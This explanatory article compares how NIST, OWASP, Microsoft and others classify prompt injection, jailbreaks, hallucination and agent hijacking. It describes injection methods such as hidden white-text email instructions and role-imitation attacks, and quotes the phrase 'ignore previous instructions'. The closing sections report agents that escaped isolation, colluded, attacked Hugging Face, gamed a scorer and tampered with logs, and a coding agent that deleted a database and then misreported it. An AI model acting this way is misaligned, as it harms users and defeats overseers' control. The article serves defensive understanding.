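# Threat taxonomies for generative AI: how prompt injection, jailbreaks, hallucination and agent hijacking are classified and risk-rated

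## What are these four threats, and what is a threat taxonomy for?

Generative AI systems produce text, images or other content on request. Most of those that work with text run on a large language model (LLM), which writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. A threat taxonomy for these systems sorts the ways they can fail or be attacked into named classes. Security teams, standards bodies and regulators have written such taxonomies, many of which also rate how serious each class or reported case is.

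Prompt injection is input that makes an LLM application follow instructions its developer did not intend it to follow. It is direct when the attacker is the user, and indirect when the attacker plants the instructions in data that the system later reads, such as a web page. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce output its safety restrictions are meant to prevent. An agent is an LLM that runs in a loop with tools and whose output causes actions. Agent hijacking is an attack that makes an agent carry out the attacker's task instead of, or as well as, the user's. Hallucination occurs when a model presents false or unsupported output as fact. It needs no attacker, and it causes harm when somebody relies on the output.

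People in the field disagree about how to distinguish these threats. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) reserves the term "prompt injection" for instructions from a third party. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also applies it to attacks by users themselves.

### The parts of an LLM application

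On its own, an LLM only turns text into more text. A developer makes an application by wrapping software around the model, and that software controls what text the model receives and what happens to its output. The input usually opens with the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, such as to act as a helpful financial assistant and keep answers short. The software then adds the user's message. If the answer depends on outside facts, the software may also look up relevant passages from documents and paste them into the input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Everything the model reads at once is called its context.

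The software may show the model's reply to the user, or it may build a command from the reply and run it without a person checking it. In an agent, the model's output names a tool and its inputs. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, repeating this loop until the task is done.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the day's messages from an assistant that can read their email, search the web and send mail. The context first holds the system prompt and the request, and the model outputs a call to the mail-reading tool. The software fetches the messages, adds their text to the context and runs the model again, and this time the model outputs the summary. During that second run, text written by strangers is in the same block as the developer's instructions.

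Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security weaknesses of LLM applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, goes further in the December 2025 essay *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, arguing that the model itself only predicts the next token and does not distinguish data from instructions. Developers do label the parts of the context and train models to give some parts more weight. OpenAI, for example, gives each instruction an authority level based on whether it comes from the company, the developer or the user, and directs its models to favour the higher level in a conflict. Such measures can make an attack less likely to work, but they do not enforce a boundary between data and instructions, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever build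 one.

The weakness mattered less when a chatbot read only what its user typed. OpenAI points out that AI tools can now browse the web, reach data in a user's other apps and take actions on the user's behalf. Each of those abilities either brings in outside text or increases what that text can affect.

### Four failures of one assistant

The email assistant can go wrong in four ways. Case A is a jailbreak, in which the user gets the assistant to write content that its restrictions prohibit, perhaps a message impersonating a bank, by presenting the request as dialogue for a play.

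In case B, a supplier sends an email with a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system that reads it to describe the supplier's offer as the cheapest. The user asks for a summary and gets a false one, through indirect prompt injection. The case is realistic. Vassilev and colleagues cite demonstrations in which planted text produced arbitrarily wrong summaries, and they list hiding the text where people cannot see it in a document as a known technique.

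Case C also starts with text in an incoming email, but this text tells the assistant to find a private file and forward it to an outside address. Because the assistant does so, this is agent hijacking. Underhill (2025), in *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that OpenAI has used nearly the same example, an email that gets an agent to forward tax documents. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) grew out of a public challenge that tested similar attacks. Participants wrote emails meant to trigger unauthorised tool calls in a simulated email assistant, and adapted them to several kinds of defence.

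Unlike case B, case C ends in a dangerous action. OpenAI, writing about agent design, says an attacker needs both a "source", a way to influence the system, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The source is the same in both cases, and the sink in case C is the tool that sends mail.

Case D involves no attacker. The user asks when a contract has to be signed. None of the emails gives a date, but the reply gives 30 June, and the user relies on it.

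### Threat, vulnerability and risk

The words for rating such failures come from older security practice. If a dental surgery keeps the key to its records room on an open hook by the front desk, the unguarded key is a vulnerability, a weakness that somebody could exploit. The threat is the event that might follow, in which someone takes the key and reads patients' files. In NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, sources of threat include human error and equipment failure as well as hostile attack, and several sources can lead to the same event. The surgery's assessment should therefore cover both a burglar and a receptionist who lends the key to the wrong person.

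An incident is something that has happened. NIST's definition covers violations of security or acceptable-use policies, as well as occurrences that potentially jeopardize information. It is therefore already an incident when staff catch a stranger holding the key, even if no file has left the drawer. Harm, which NIST also calls impact, is the damage itself, such as a patient's medical history reaching an employer.

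Severity is how bad the consequences would be if somebody exploited the weakness. It depends on the setting. The key on the hook matters little if the room holds old appointment cards, but a great deal if it holds medical histories. NIST estimates likelihood by combining the chance that the event begins within a stated period with the chance that it then causes harm. If there is a one-in-ten chance that someone takes the key this year, and half of such thefts would end with a stranger reading a file, the likelihood of harm this year is one in twenty. Risk combines likelihood with severity. NIST prescribes no formula for combining them, and it cautions that risk assessments are often not precise measurements.

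All this applies to the email assistant too, but some likelihoods are harder to estimate than others. NIST bases the likelihood of an attack on the adversary's intent, capability and choice of target, and the likelihood of an accident on historical evidence and other data. The likelihood of cases B and C therefore depends partly on whether anyone sends such an email to this particular user, which a developer cannot learn by testing the assistant. Case D is easier to estimate, because a developer could ask the assistant about a few hundred contracts and count the false dates, although the count would not show whether users would check those dates.

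Severity varies a good deal even within a single class. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, a centre within NIST that tests AI systems, contrasts two cases of agent hijacking, one in which the agent sends a harmless email and one in which it sends out a large amount of the user's data. If the developer removes every tool that can send information out, case C cannot happen, however easy the model is to manipulate. NIST similarly notes that organisations that run no database systems have no exposure to attacks on databases.

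### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists usually classify damage by which of three properties of information it breaks. In NIST's glossary, confidentiality means that information does not reach unauthorised people, integrity means that it stays accurate and complete, and availability means that authorised people can access it when they need it. Case C breaks confidentiality and Case B breaks integrity. None of the four cases breaks availability, but planted text can. Vassilev and colleagues describe injected instructions that tell the model to do a long task before it answers, or that forbid it to use its search tool.

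Case A fits the triad badly because no private information leaks, no record changes and the service keeps running. The user gets what they wanted, and the person who could be harmed is whoever receives the fake bank message. Vassilev and colleagues add a separate category, misuse enablement, for attacks that bypass the owner's restrictions on how a system is used.

Case D is awkward for a different reason. The reply is wrong, but the emails are intact and nobody has tampered with anything. Vassilev and colleagues study attacks and exclude inaccuracies that no adversary caused. NIST's risk guide comes closer to covering the case, since it counts errors and failures as sources of threat. But it defines a threat as something that does damage through unauthorised access, disclosure, destruction or modification of information, or through loss of service, and an invented date is not obviously any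 of these.

### What people use taxonomies for

The most basic use of a threat taxonomy is to provide a shared vocabulary. Vassilev and colleagues present theirs as a step towards a common language that later standards and practice guides can draw on. A tester and a software vendor can compare findings if they mean the same thing by "indirect prompt injection", but not if one of them uses "jailbreak" for any attack on a model.

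Companies also need classes for triage, to decide who should handle each report about the assistant. Case A would naturally go to the staff who set usage policies and train the model to refuse, case C to engineers who can restrict the mail tool, and case D to people who work on accuracy. The person who labels a report may therefore decide who handles it before anyone has investigated it.

The label can also determine the defence, so a wrong label can do damage. David C wrote his essay because he had noticed experienced web security people treating prompt injection as a relative of SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Vassilev and colleagues make the same comparison, since in both attacks text that should have been data works as an instruction. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending commands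 and data to the database separately, so that it can never interpret the data as a command. David C objects when developers infer that LLMs have an equivalent fix. Those developers will look for a product that stops prompt injection, and he warns against any that claims to.

He would rather class the problem as a "confused deputy" flaw, in which a component with high privileges makes a request on behalf of someone who lacks them. A developer who takes this view assumes that an attacker will sometimes succeed, and sets fixed limits, outside the model, on what the assistant can do. For example, the assistant could lose access to its privileged tools whenever it processes mail from strangers. A filter for the phrase "ignore previous instructions" is much less effective, since an attacker can reword the phrase endlessly. The limit on tools would block case C, but it would not prevent cases A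 and D or the false summary in case B, which requires no privileged tool.

Counting incidents also requires someone to assign each event to a class from the available evidence. Cases B and D look alike to the user because in both the assistant stated something untrue. Only someone who can inspect the context and search it for the hidden line can tell them apart. Priorities can differ from incident counts. Prompt injection topped the August 2026 list of LLM risks from OWASP, a security non-profit, despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

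Some classes have legal effect. In US federal procurement rules, *3004.470-2 Definitions* defines an incident as any occurrence that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information without lawful authority, or any violation of law, security policy or acceptable-use policy. Case C clearly qualifies. Case A probably does too, as a violation of acceptable-use policy, although it puts no information at risk. Case D depends on whether a false date in a reply counts as a loss of integrity, which a lawyer could argue either way.

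One scheme will struggle to do all these jobs, because they call for sorting by different features.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the trouble starts | The user's request | An outsider's email | An outsider's email | The model's own output |
| What results | Prohibited text | A false summary | A private file leaves | A false deadline |
| Who suffers first | People outside the conversation | The user | The user | The user |
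| Property lost | None of the three | Integrity | Confidentiality | Open to argument |

An engineer choosing defences will want to group cases B and C, since both arrive through the mailbox. Someone studying harm to users has more reason to group B with D, because both leave the user believing something false. NIST notes that some taxonomies of threat sources sort by type of adverse impact. A scheme could in principle record every row of the table, but the person who files a report often knows only the second row. In practice, organisations translate between schemes. For example, OWASP (2026) maps the risks on its list to several other frameworks, including one from NIST and OWASP's separate list for agents.

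## What separates a jailbreak from a prompt injection?

Security writers often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably. Simon Willison (2024), the software developer who named prompt injection in September 2022, objected to this in the post "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing".

*Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes Willison, who distinguishes the two attacks by what they target. Prompt injection targets an application by exploiting the way it joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text. Jailbreaking targets the model itself and tries to subvert its built-in safety filters. If the application hasn't joined trusted text to untrusted text, Willison does not count the attack as prompt injection.

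Suppose a developer builds an app by telling a model to translate all user input into French. A user asks for a limerick instead and gets one. This is prompt injection, although a limerick breaks no safety rule. If a user talks a model with no system prompt into writing something its maker trained it to refuse, that is a jailbreak but not a prompt injection.

The distinction was not obvious even to specialists. Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, recalled that he used to treat jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection, one that tricked a model, usually a chatbot, into breaking a company's terms of service. A discussion on X changed his mind. According to Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, it began when Riley Goodside presented an attack that used invisible text. Another poster questioned whether this was prompt injection, and Willison replied with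 his distinction.

### Where NIST, OWASP and Microsoft draw the line

In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues first consider the attacker's position. When the attacker is the system's main user, they call the attack a direct prompting attack. It is also a direct prompt injection if the user's instructions are combined with higher-trust ones, such as the system prompt, which is close to Willison's condition. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack that aims to get round restrictions on the model's output, so one message can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection. But a user who extracts a confidential system prompt may have performed an injection without a jailbreak. Indirect injection requires no access to the chat, only control of a resource that the system will read, such as a web page.

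OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines prompt injection broadly, as any case where prompts alter a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. It treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the model disregards its safety protocols entirely. The definition does not require an attacker. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a company hides an instruction in a job description to identify applications written with AI, and an applicant who is unaware of the instruction triggers it by using an LLM to improve a CV. According to OWASP's list of related frameworks, MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, has separate entries for jailbreaks and prompt injection, and divides prompt injection into direct and indirect versions.

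OWASP's August 2026 edition still classes jailbreaking as prompt injection but, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells AI testing tools, makes it a subset of direct injection. A jailbreak differs from other direct injections in the attacker's goal, which is specifically to make the model violate its safety protocols.

Microsoft's version is the simplest. *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks*, a December 2024 company article by Ho, divides "prompt attacks" into two types. In a direct attack, or jailbreak, someone types malicious prompts into the system. An indirect attack hides the instructions in an email, document or website. Ho traces the word "jailbreak" to smartphone owners who broke their phones out of the manufacturer's restrictions.

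### Four tests, applied to the email assistant

These definitions rely on different facts about an attack, and it helps to check each fact separately:

- who attacks
- who suffers
- whose rule the attack breaks
- whether the attack depends on joining untrusted text to trusted text

The email assistant's first three failures are fairly easy to test. In case A, the user gets the assistant to write a message impersonating a bank. In case B, a supplier's hidden text makes the assistant's summary false. In case C, a stranger's email causes the assistant to forward a private file.

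A harder case, listed in the table as the planted jailbreak, combines features of A and B. A stranger's email contains a jailbreak. When the user asks for a summary of the email, the assistant adds a convincing fake message from the user's bank, which its restrictions should have prevented.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C | Planted jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The user | An outsider | An outsider | An outsider |
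| Who suffers | Whoever receives the fake message | The user | The user | The user |
| Whose rule the attack breaks | The model maker's | The user's, who asked for a true summary | The user's, who never agreed to share the file | The model maker's and the user's |
| Does it depend on the join? | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Case A is "probably not" prompt injection, even though the assistant has a system prompt and the user's message therefore joins trusted text. The same happens in almost any commercial application, so if the join alone were enough, nearly every jailbreak of a deployed product would count as prompt injection. Willison's wording is narrower and requires the attack to work through the join. An investigator could check this by sending the same request to the bare model. If the model still writes the bank message, the join contributed nothing. But if only the developer's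 system prompt bans impersonating banks, the bare model has no such rule to break, and the attack on the assistant looks much more like injection. The classification can therefore depend on where the rule is written, which the person reporting the incident may not know.

None of the four definitions depends on who is harmed. Knowing who the attacker is does not always identify the victim, though people often assume it does. The assumption often holds for indirect injection, where Vassilev and colleagues observe that the main user is in many cases the victim, but it is less safe for direct attacks. OWASP's *2. Input threats*, part of a separate guide to AI security, states that a direct injection affects only the user who makes it, unless several users share a context. Case A is a counterexample, as are some of the guide's own examples, which include a request for police officers' home addresses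 and an attempt to get a company's chatbot to make legally binding statements.

Cases B and C are indirect attacks under every definition, but the definitions differ on the planted jailbreak and the translation app.

| | Case A | Planted jailbreak | Limerick from the translation app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison | Jailbreak | Both | Prompt injection |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Jailbreak, perhaps also direct injection | Indirect injection; unclear whether also a jailbreak | Direct injection |
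| OWASP, 2025 list | Jailbreak, and so also injection | Both | Direct injection |
| OWASP's 2026 list, according to Respan | Jailbreak, and so also direct injection | Indirect injection | Direct injection |
| Ho, for Microsoft | Jailbreak | Indirect prompt attack | Jailbreak |

The "unclear" in the second row comes from an inconsistency in NIST's taxonomy. In their glossary, Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack, which only the main user can carry out. But their chapter on indirect injection includes jailbreaking as a technique an attacker can use to replace the system prompt with malicious instructions. The contradiction is plainer with the limerick, which is injection and not a jailbreak for Willison, but a jailbreak under Microsoft's definition because the user typed it. Two companies that exchanged jailbreak counts under these definitions would be counting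 different things.

### What the label changes in a defence

OWASP classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection but recommends a different remedy for it. Developers can mitigate prompt injection with safeguards in system prompts and input handling, but preventing jailbreaks takes continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. A company that builds its assistant on another firm's model can change its own input handling right away, but it may have to wait for the supplier to improve the model's safety training.

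The remedies for jailbreaks and prompt injections do overlap. Vassilev and colleagues also list training as a defence against indirect injection, in particular training models to follow a hierarchy of trust among the texts they read. They note that developers have designed many LLM-based detectors to catch both direct and indirect attacks. A filter can check everything that enters the context without identifying who wrote it.

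After an attack, though, it matters who was responsible. Vassilev and colleagues list banning malicious users and checking identities among the responses to direct injection. That could work in case A, but in cases B and C the account belongs to the victim, so a ban would punish the user and leave the sender of the email free to target someone else.

Investigators also have to look in different places. OWASP warns that a jailbreak can develop over a conversation, with the agent refusing on the first turn and complying by the tenth, so checking each request separately may miss it. In case B a single email is enough, and the user's messages are innocent. Ho reports that Microsoft's researchers have found that "spotlighting", prompting techniques that help a model tell valid instructions from planted ones, can reduce the risk from indirect attacks. It would do little in case A, where the request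 comes from the user.

The planted jailbreak would get past a team that chose its defences by a single label. If the team classified it as indirect injection and removed the assistant's ability to send mail, the fake bank message would still appear in the summary. If the team classified it as a jailbreak and reviewed what the user typed, they would find only an ordinary request for a summary. Catching this attack requires a control on incoming mail or a check for prohibited content in the output, and preferably both.

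### The SQL analogy and the confusable deputy

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because both attacks join untrusted input to a trusted command. The comparison explains the cause correctly, but David C calls it dangerous because it can mislead people about how to fix the problem.

SQL injection is nearly 30 years old. By David C's account, attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL had become a core part of many websites, few of which had dealt with the risk. A decade of breaches then led to better defaults, and the flaw is now rare in websites. David C fears that prompt injection will cause a similar wave of breaches as developers put generative AI into most applications, but this time without an equivalent of the parameterised query to end it. Taking the analogy with SQL injection at face value could therefore lead people to expect, wrongly, that prompt injection will become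 rare too.

The analogy can also encourage weak defences. *Prompt Injection*, a community page by Sarsekar and Mirzan on OWASP's website, compares the attack to traditional command injection and describes it as a way to "jailbreak" a model into ignoring earlier instructions. The first mitigation it lists is input sanitisation, including a filter for known dangerous phrases, which is the kind of measure David C warns about.

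David C prefers to compare the LLM to a confused deputy, but he calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that nobody can fully repair an LLM in this respect. If a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains after its designers have limited what an attack can do, it may not be a good use of an LLM. His advice to cut off privileged tools rests on a rule, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X, that an LLM's privileges should drop to the level of the party whose text it is processing. Willison coined the analogy that David C criticises, but they support much the same defence.

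Microsoft was more hopeful a year earlier, when Ho wrote that newer models should improve on the architecture that lets these attacks work. OWASP's 2026 entry is closer to David C's position. According to Respan, OWASP acknowledges in it that there is no clean equivalent to a parameterised query.

The deputy comparison fits case C well, since the assistant can open the user's files and the stranger cannot. It fits case A badly because the user who wants a fake bank message is not using anyone else's access. The model could already write the message, but its maker had trained it not to.

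### Evidence from inside the models

David C reasons from how LLMs work in general, while Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how particular models internally process the tags meant to separate instructions from data. Chat software puts these tags around each part of the context to mark its role: system prompt, user message, the model's own reasoning, its reply, or tool output. A command should carry authority when it comes from a user message but none when it appears in a web page fetched by a tool.

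Ye and colleagues took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in each of the five kinds of tag in turn. They recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads, and trained a simple classifier called a probe to predict the tag from them. Because the wording was identical under every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags in place, the probe assigned the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% when they removed all the tags and 85% when they wrapped the entire conversation in user tags. Even with user tags, the probe assigned the same passages only a 2% probability of being user text, so the style of the writing affected the result more than the tags did. Ye and colleagues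 call this role confusion, meaning that text acquires the authority of a trusted role by sounding like it.

To test whether role imitation matters for security, researchers built an attack in which untrusted text imitates a more trusted role and tried it on six models. On a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, ordinary jailbreaks and unmodified requests succeeded at most 4% of the time, while the imitation succeeded 17–52% of the time on the GPT-5 models and more than 80% on the other three. The attack also worked through a web page that an agent had to summarise. Standard injections there succeeded 0–2% of the time on every model except one, and the imitation raised the rates to 56–70%.

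Ye and colleagues then had another LLM reword the attack texts to keep the argument but remove the telltale style. Average success fell from 61% to 10%. This is better evidence of cause than the probe readings alone, although rewording may change more than style. In a separate set of 1,000 attempts to use standard injections to make an agent send out data, success rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. The imitation tests used six OpenAI models from 2025, so the exact rates may not carry over to current systems.

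The results also suggest caution about good test scores. A model can resist a planted command because it identifies the text as data, or because the command resembles attacks in its training data. Ye and colleagues believe that current defences rely mainly on the second kind of resistance, which fails when an attacker tries something unfamiliar.

### One class or two?

Role confusion is the best technical argument for putting jailbreaks and prompt injections in a single class. The same weakness let attacks through from both the user and a web page, so classifying attacks by who typed the text would separate ones that share a cause. A merged class is also easier to apply. Someone who reports a strange output rarely knows whether a user or a planted document caused it, and under OWASP's broad definition that person can file the report without finding out.

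But the shared cause does not explain every jailbreak. Ye and colleagues define prompt injection as low-privilege text taking over the authority of a higher-privilege role, and they note that jailbreaking is broader. In case A, the user asks for dialogue for a play and does not impersonate anyone. Vassilev and colleagues would probably classify this as a "competing objectives" attack, which sets a model's instruction-following against its safety goals.

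A strong reason to keep jailbreaks and prompt injections in separate classes is that a perfect fix for one would not fix the other. A model that always correctly identified the source of every piece of text would ignore the hidden commands in cases B and C, but it would still face the problem in case A, because the user really did ask for a play. A model that never produced prohibited content would resist both case A and the planted jailbreak, but it could still tell the user that the supplier's offer was the cheapest, since no safety rule forbids naming a cheap supplier.

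The evidence favours a boundary close to Willison's over Microsoft's. The repair depends on whether the attacker's text gained authority it should not have had, and a user can cause that as well as an outsider can. The two classes can also overlap. A report form could have one field for how the attacker's text gained its influence and another for which restriction failed, if any did. The planted jailbreak would need an entry in both fields, and each entry would lead to a different repair.

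## When does a prompt injection become agent hijacking?

Cases B and C both begin with an outsider's email, and every definition of indirect prompt injection covers both. They diverge partway through the assistant's loop, so the user reads a false sentence in case B, while a private file leaves the user's account in case C.

### From planted text to a sent file

First, the planted text enters the context when the mail-reading tool fetches the stranger's email along with the day's other messages. So far, case C goes no further than case B. The context contains an instruction from a stranger, and the model may well ignore it.

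If the model does not ignore the planted instruction, it takes up a new goal. "Goal" is shorthand, since an observer can see only that the model's next outputs follow the instruction. CAISI ran its hijacking experiments on AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich, which gives each scenario a legitimate user task and a malicious injection task. In case B the assistant stays on the user task, summarising the mail, but gets one supplier's offer wrong. In case C it starts looking for a private file, which the user never asked it to do. It may also finish the summary, and then the user notices nothing odd.

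The next step is the tool call. Case C needs two, one to find the file and one to send it. The search result returns to the context, and the model uses it to make the second call. Case B also involves a tool call, to fetch the mail, but the user asked for that one. Tool calls pass through code that the developer wrote, and that code can refuse to send a file to an unknown address even if the email has misled the model.

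Finally, the action takes effect outside the conversation. The file arrives in a stranger's mailbox, and the user can't retrieve it through the chat. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), issued by CAISI, covers only agents that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". The false summary in case B makes no such change. It does harm only if the user believes it, and a user who checks the other quotes loses nothing, whereas the harm in case C doesn't depend on anyone believing anything.

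These steps do not always occur together. Suppose the assistant must ask before it sends mail to a new address. It finds the file and asks, and the user says no. In this refused request, the model adopted the attacker's goal and called a tool, but nothing left the account. Or suppose the user has told the assistant to order from the cheapest supplier, and the false claim from case B leads it to order from the wrong one. This mistaken order has an effect in the outside world, but arguably involves no new goal, because the assistant is still trying to buy from the cheapest supplier.

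### What the definitions require

In its post about the experiments, CAISI calls agent hijacking "a type of indirect prompt injection". About a year later, in NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the same centre wrote of "agent hijacking, also known as indirect prompt injection". Taken literally, the later phrase would make case B a hijacking. CAISI probably did not intend that, since both posts describe attacks on agents that lead to harmful actions.

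A smaller difference in wording may matter more. Under the earlier definition, the planted instructions must cause the agent to take harmful actions, while under the later one the attacker only has to be aiming for that, so a failed attempt counts as a hijacking only under the later definition. The later post is about a competition with more than 250,000 attack attempts, and anyone counting "hijackings" in it would need to know which definition applied.

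In December 2025 OWASP (2025) published a separate list of ten risks for agentic applications. In his slides *Agentic Security*, the list's co-lead, Sotiropoulos (2026), describes the first entry, Agent Goal Hijack, as an attacker using an agent's natural-language input to alter its intended goals. His example closely resembles case C. A user asks Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an email thread that contains a hidden instruction, and the agent instead sends earlier emails and attachments to an outsider. He presents it as a variant of EchoLeak, a real exploit that used the victim's own permissions to leak data from Copilot without the victim clicking anything.

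This entry is broader than CAISI's definitions because it covers any natural-language input. A customer who types instructions into a shop's refund agent, and so gets money they are not owed, has hijacked its goal, even though the attack was direct. The entry may be narrower in another way, because it requires the agent's goal to change. OWASP's terminology is unsettled on this point. One of Sotiropoulos's slides lists the same entry as "Agent Behavior Hijack", a name that would easily cover the mistaken order.

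| | CAISI's earlier post | CAISI's later post, read literally | OWASP's Agent Goal Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case B, the false summary | No, unless a summary counts as an action | Yes | Doubtful |
| Case C, the forwarded file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The refused request | No, since no harmful action followed | Yes | Yes |
| The mistaken order | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, since the goal is the same |
| The refund agent | No | No | Yes |

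Case B is "doubtful" in the last column because the sources differ on whether it counts as a goal hijack. Sotiropoulos includes manipulated outputs among the effects of a goal hijack. Snyk, a security company that teaches a lesson on the entry, would exclude the case because it defines goal hijack as redirecting behaviour over several steps, while traditional prompt injection alters a single output.

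### A technique, an outcome or a class of its own?

The argument for treating hijacking as a technique is that the attacker does the same thing in both cases: they write an email containing an instruction, often without knowing what the assistant can do. If the assistant has no tool for sending mail, the email from case C produces an odd summary at worst. It would be strange for an attack's name to depend on a setting in the victim's software. Treating hijacking as a technique also lets people who write tests and filters name the attack before any damage occurs.

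Several techniques can lead to the same result. Snyk lists prompt manipulation, malicious data sources and forged communications as routes to a goal hijack. When a private file reaches a stranger, an investigator learns of the leak long before learning how it happened. CAISI also scores its tests by outcome, counting an agent as hijacked only if it completes the injection task.

The argument for a separate class is that an agent runs in a loop, so a planted sentence can steer a series of actions, each building on the result of the last, whereas in a chatbot it can spoil a reply. The loop also allows for controls that would do nothing about case B, such as an approval step before sending or a monitor that watches the sequence of calls. Steve Wilson, the founder of OWASP's LLM list, leans toward this view in OWASP's September announcement (2026), arguing that security must assume AI "will sometimes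 fail or be fooled" and must put enforceable controls around what these systems can access and do. It is hard to decide where such a class would begin, however, because case C takes only two extra tool calls and a chatbot that searches the web already runs in a loop.

Treating hijacking as an outcome handles the difficult cases best. Case C is then an indirect prompt injection by technique and a hijacking by result, so both labels apply. This approach also suggests that an injection becomes a hijacking when the agent calls a tool to advance the attacker's task, which is a workable threshold. Only text has changed until that call, and the damage afterwards depends on permissions, approval rules and chance. The refused request would count as a hijacking that did no harm, though a security team would certainly want to know about it. The mistaken order remains hard to classify because a single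 tool call both serves the attacker and follows the user's instructions.

### Neighbouring labels for the same event

OWASP's lists contain several other entries that could apply to case C. They overlap because they describe different parts of the event.

An assistant can have excessive agency before any hostile email arrives, and even for years without incident. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the term means that a system has more functionality, permissions or autonomy than necessary. An assistant that only summarises mail does not need a tool for sending it (functionality), access to private files (permissions) or the freedom to send without asking (autonomy). Removing any one of the three would stop case C.

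Excessive agency moved from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 LLM list, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of Zenity, a security company that backs the list, said in the announcement that expert judgment and incident records match more clearly on this risk than on any other. He concludes that the task is to contain "what a fooled agent can reach before it acts". Zenity has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion matches David C's advice to set limits outside the model.

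Tool misuse describes the action itself. Sotiropoulos applies the term to agents that use legitimate tools, with the right permissions, to harmful effect. In his example, an agent has a tool that accepts requests such as "clean old items", and an attacker's input tricks it into treating valid records as old and deleting them. The agent is still cleaning up, as its user wanted, so this is tool misuse without an obvious change of goal. The mistaken order fits better under tool misuse than under Agent Goal Hijack, and Case C qualifies for both.

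In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false content into the notes that many agents keep between sessions, where it can influence tasks that begin after the original email is gone. Sotiropoulos cites an attack on the long-term memory of Google's Gemini in which the effects appeared weeks later. If the email in case C had also left a note telling the assistant to copy future contracts to the same address, deleting the email would not end the attack.

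A cascading failure is a fault that spreads from one agent to others. In Sotiropoulos's example, an agent that watches a network mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and other agents accept the alert and shut systems down. He allows that the false alert could come from either a hallucination or an injection, so the term doesn't identify the cause. Case C involves only one assistant, so it is not a cascade, but it could become one if the assistant passed the stranger's instruction to an agent that handles payments.

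Rogue Agents is the last entry on the agentic list, and the hardest to apply. Sotiropoulos defines it as compromised or malicious agents that deviate from their intended goals, collude, copy themselves or hijack workflows. The security vendor PointGuard AI explains in *OWASP ASI10* that the entry concerns how an agent behaves once it has begun to diverge. A prompt injection or a goal hijack may have started the divergence, but those have their own entries. Snyk adds that each action of a rogue agent can look reasonable when a rule checks it in isolation, and that the danger comes from the pattern. An assistant would qualify if it kept looking for more files to send in later sessions, but would hardly qualify if it forwarded one file and then went back to summarising mail.

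Sotiropoulos's example of a rogue agent involves no attacker. A coding agent from Replit hallucinated a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about what had happened. This entry therefore covers agents that go wrong much like hijacked ones, even though nobody has hijacked them.

### Two incidents without an outside attacker

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that their main motive was to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible,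 and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR, an independent evaluator, relied on often unreliable AI agents for much of its analysis, so its figures are approximate.

Agent Goal Hijack describes most of this poorly, because the agents were working towards a passing score from the start and changed only their means when they joined the attack. But METR also found "recruiter" agents that pressed others to sacrifice their own tasks for the benefit of the group by running experiments likely to ruin them. An agent that agreed had dropped its assigned task because of text that another agent put into its context. Sotiropoulos lists other agents' output as one place where attackers hide new goals, so Agent Goal Hijack fits the agents that agreed, provided that one agent can count as another's attacker.

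Rogue Agents covers more of the incident. The agents colluded, went beyond the scope of their tasks and recognised that they had done so, and tried to tamper with the records of their own activity. The definition's phrase "compromised or malicious" fits awkwardly, since METR attributes the attack to the agents' own efforts to cheat and not to an intruder. The incident was also something of a cascade, because much of the collective effort, including the attack, grew out of one shared mistake. The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI had not implemented any such check, and by METR's account they could already have cheated successfully.

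For Hugging Face, this was an ordinary intrusion by an outside attacker. OWASP wrote its lists mainly for organisations that build or run AI applications, so they are less useful to a third party under attack.

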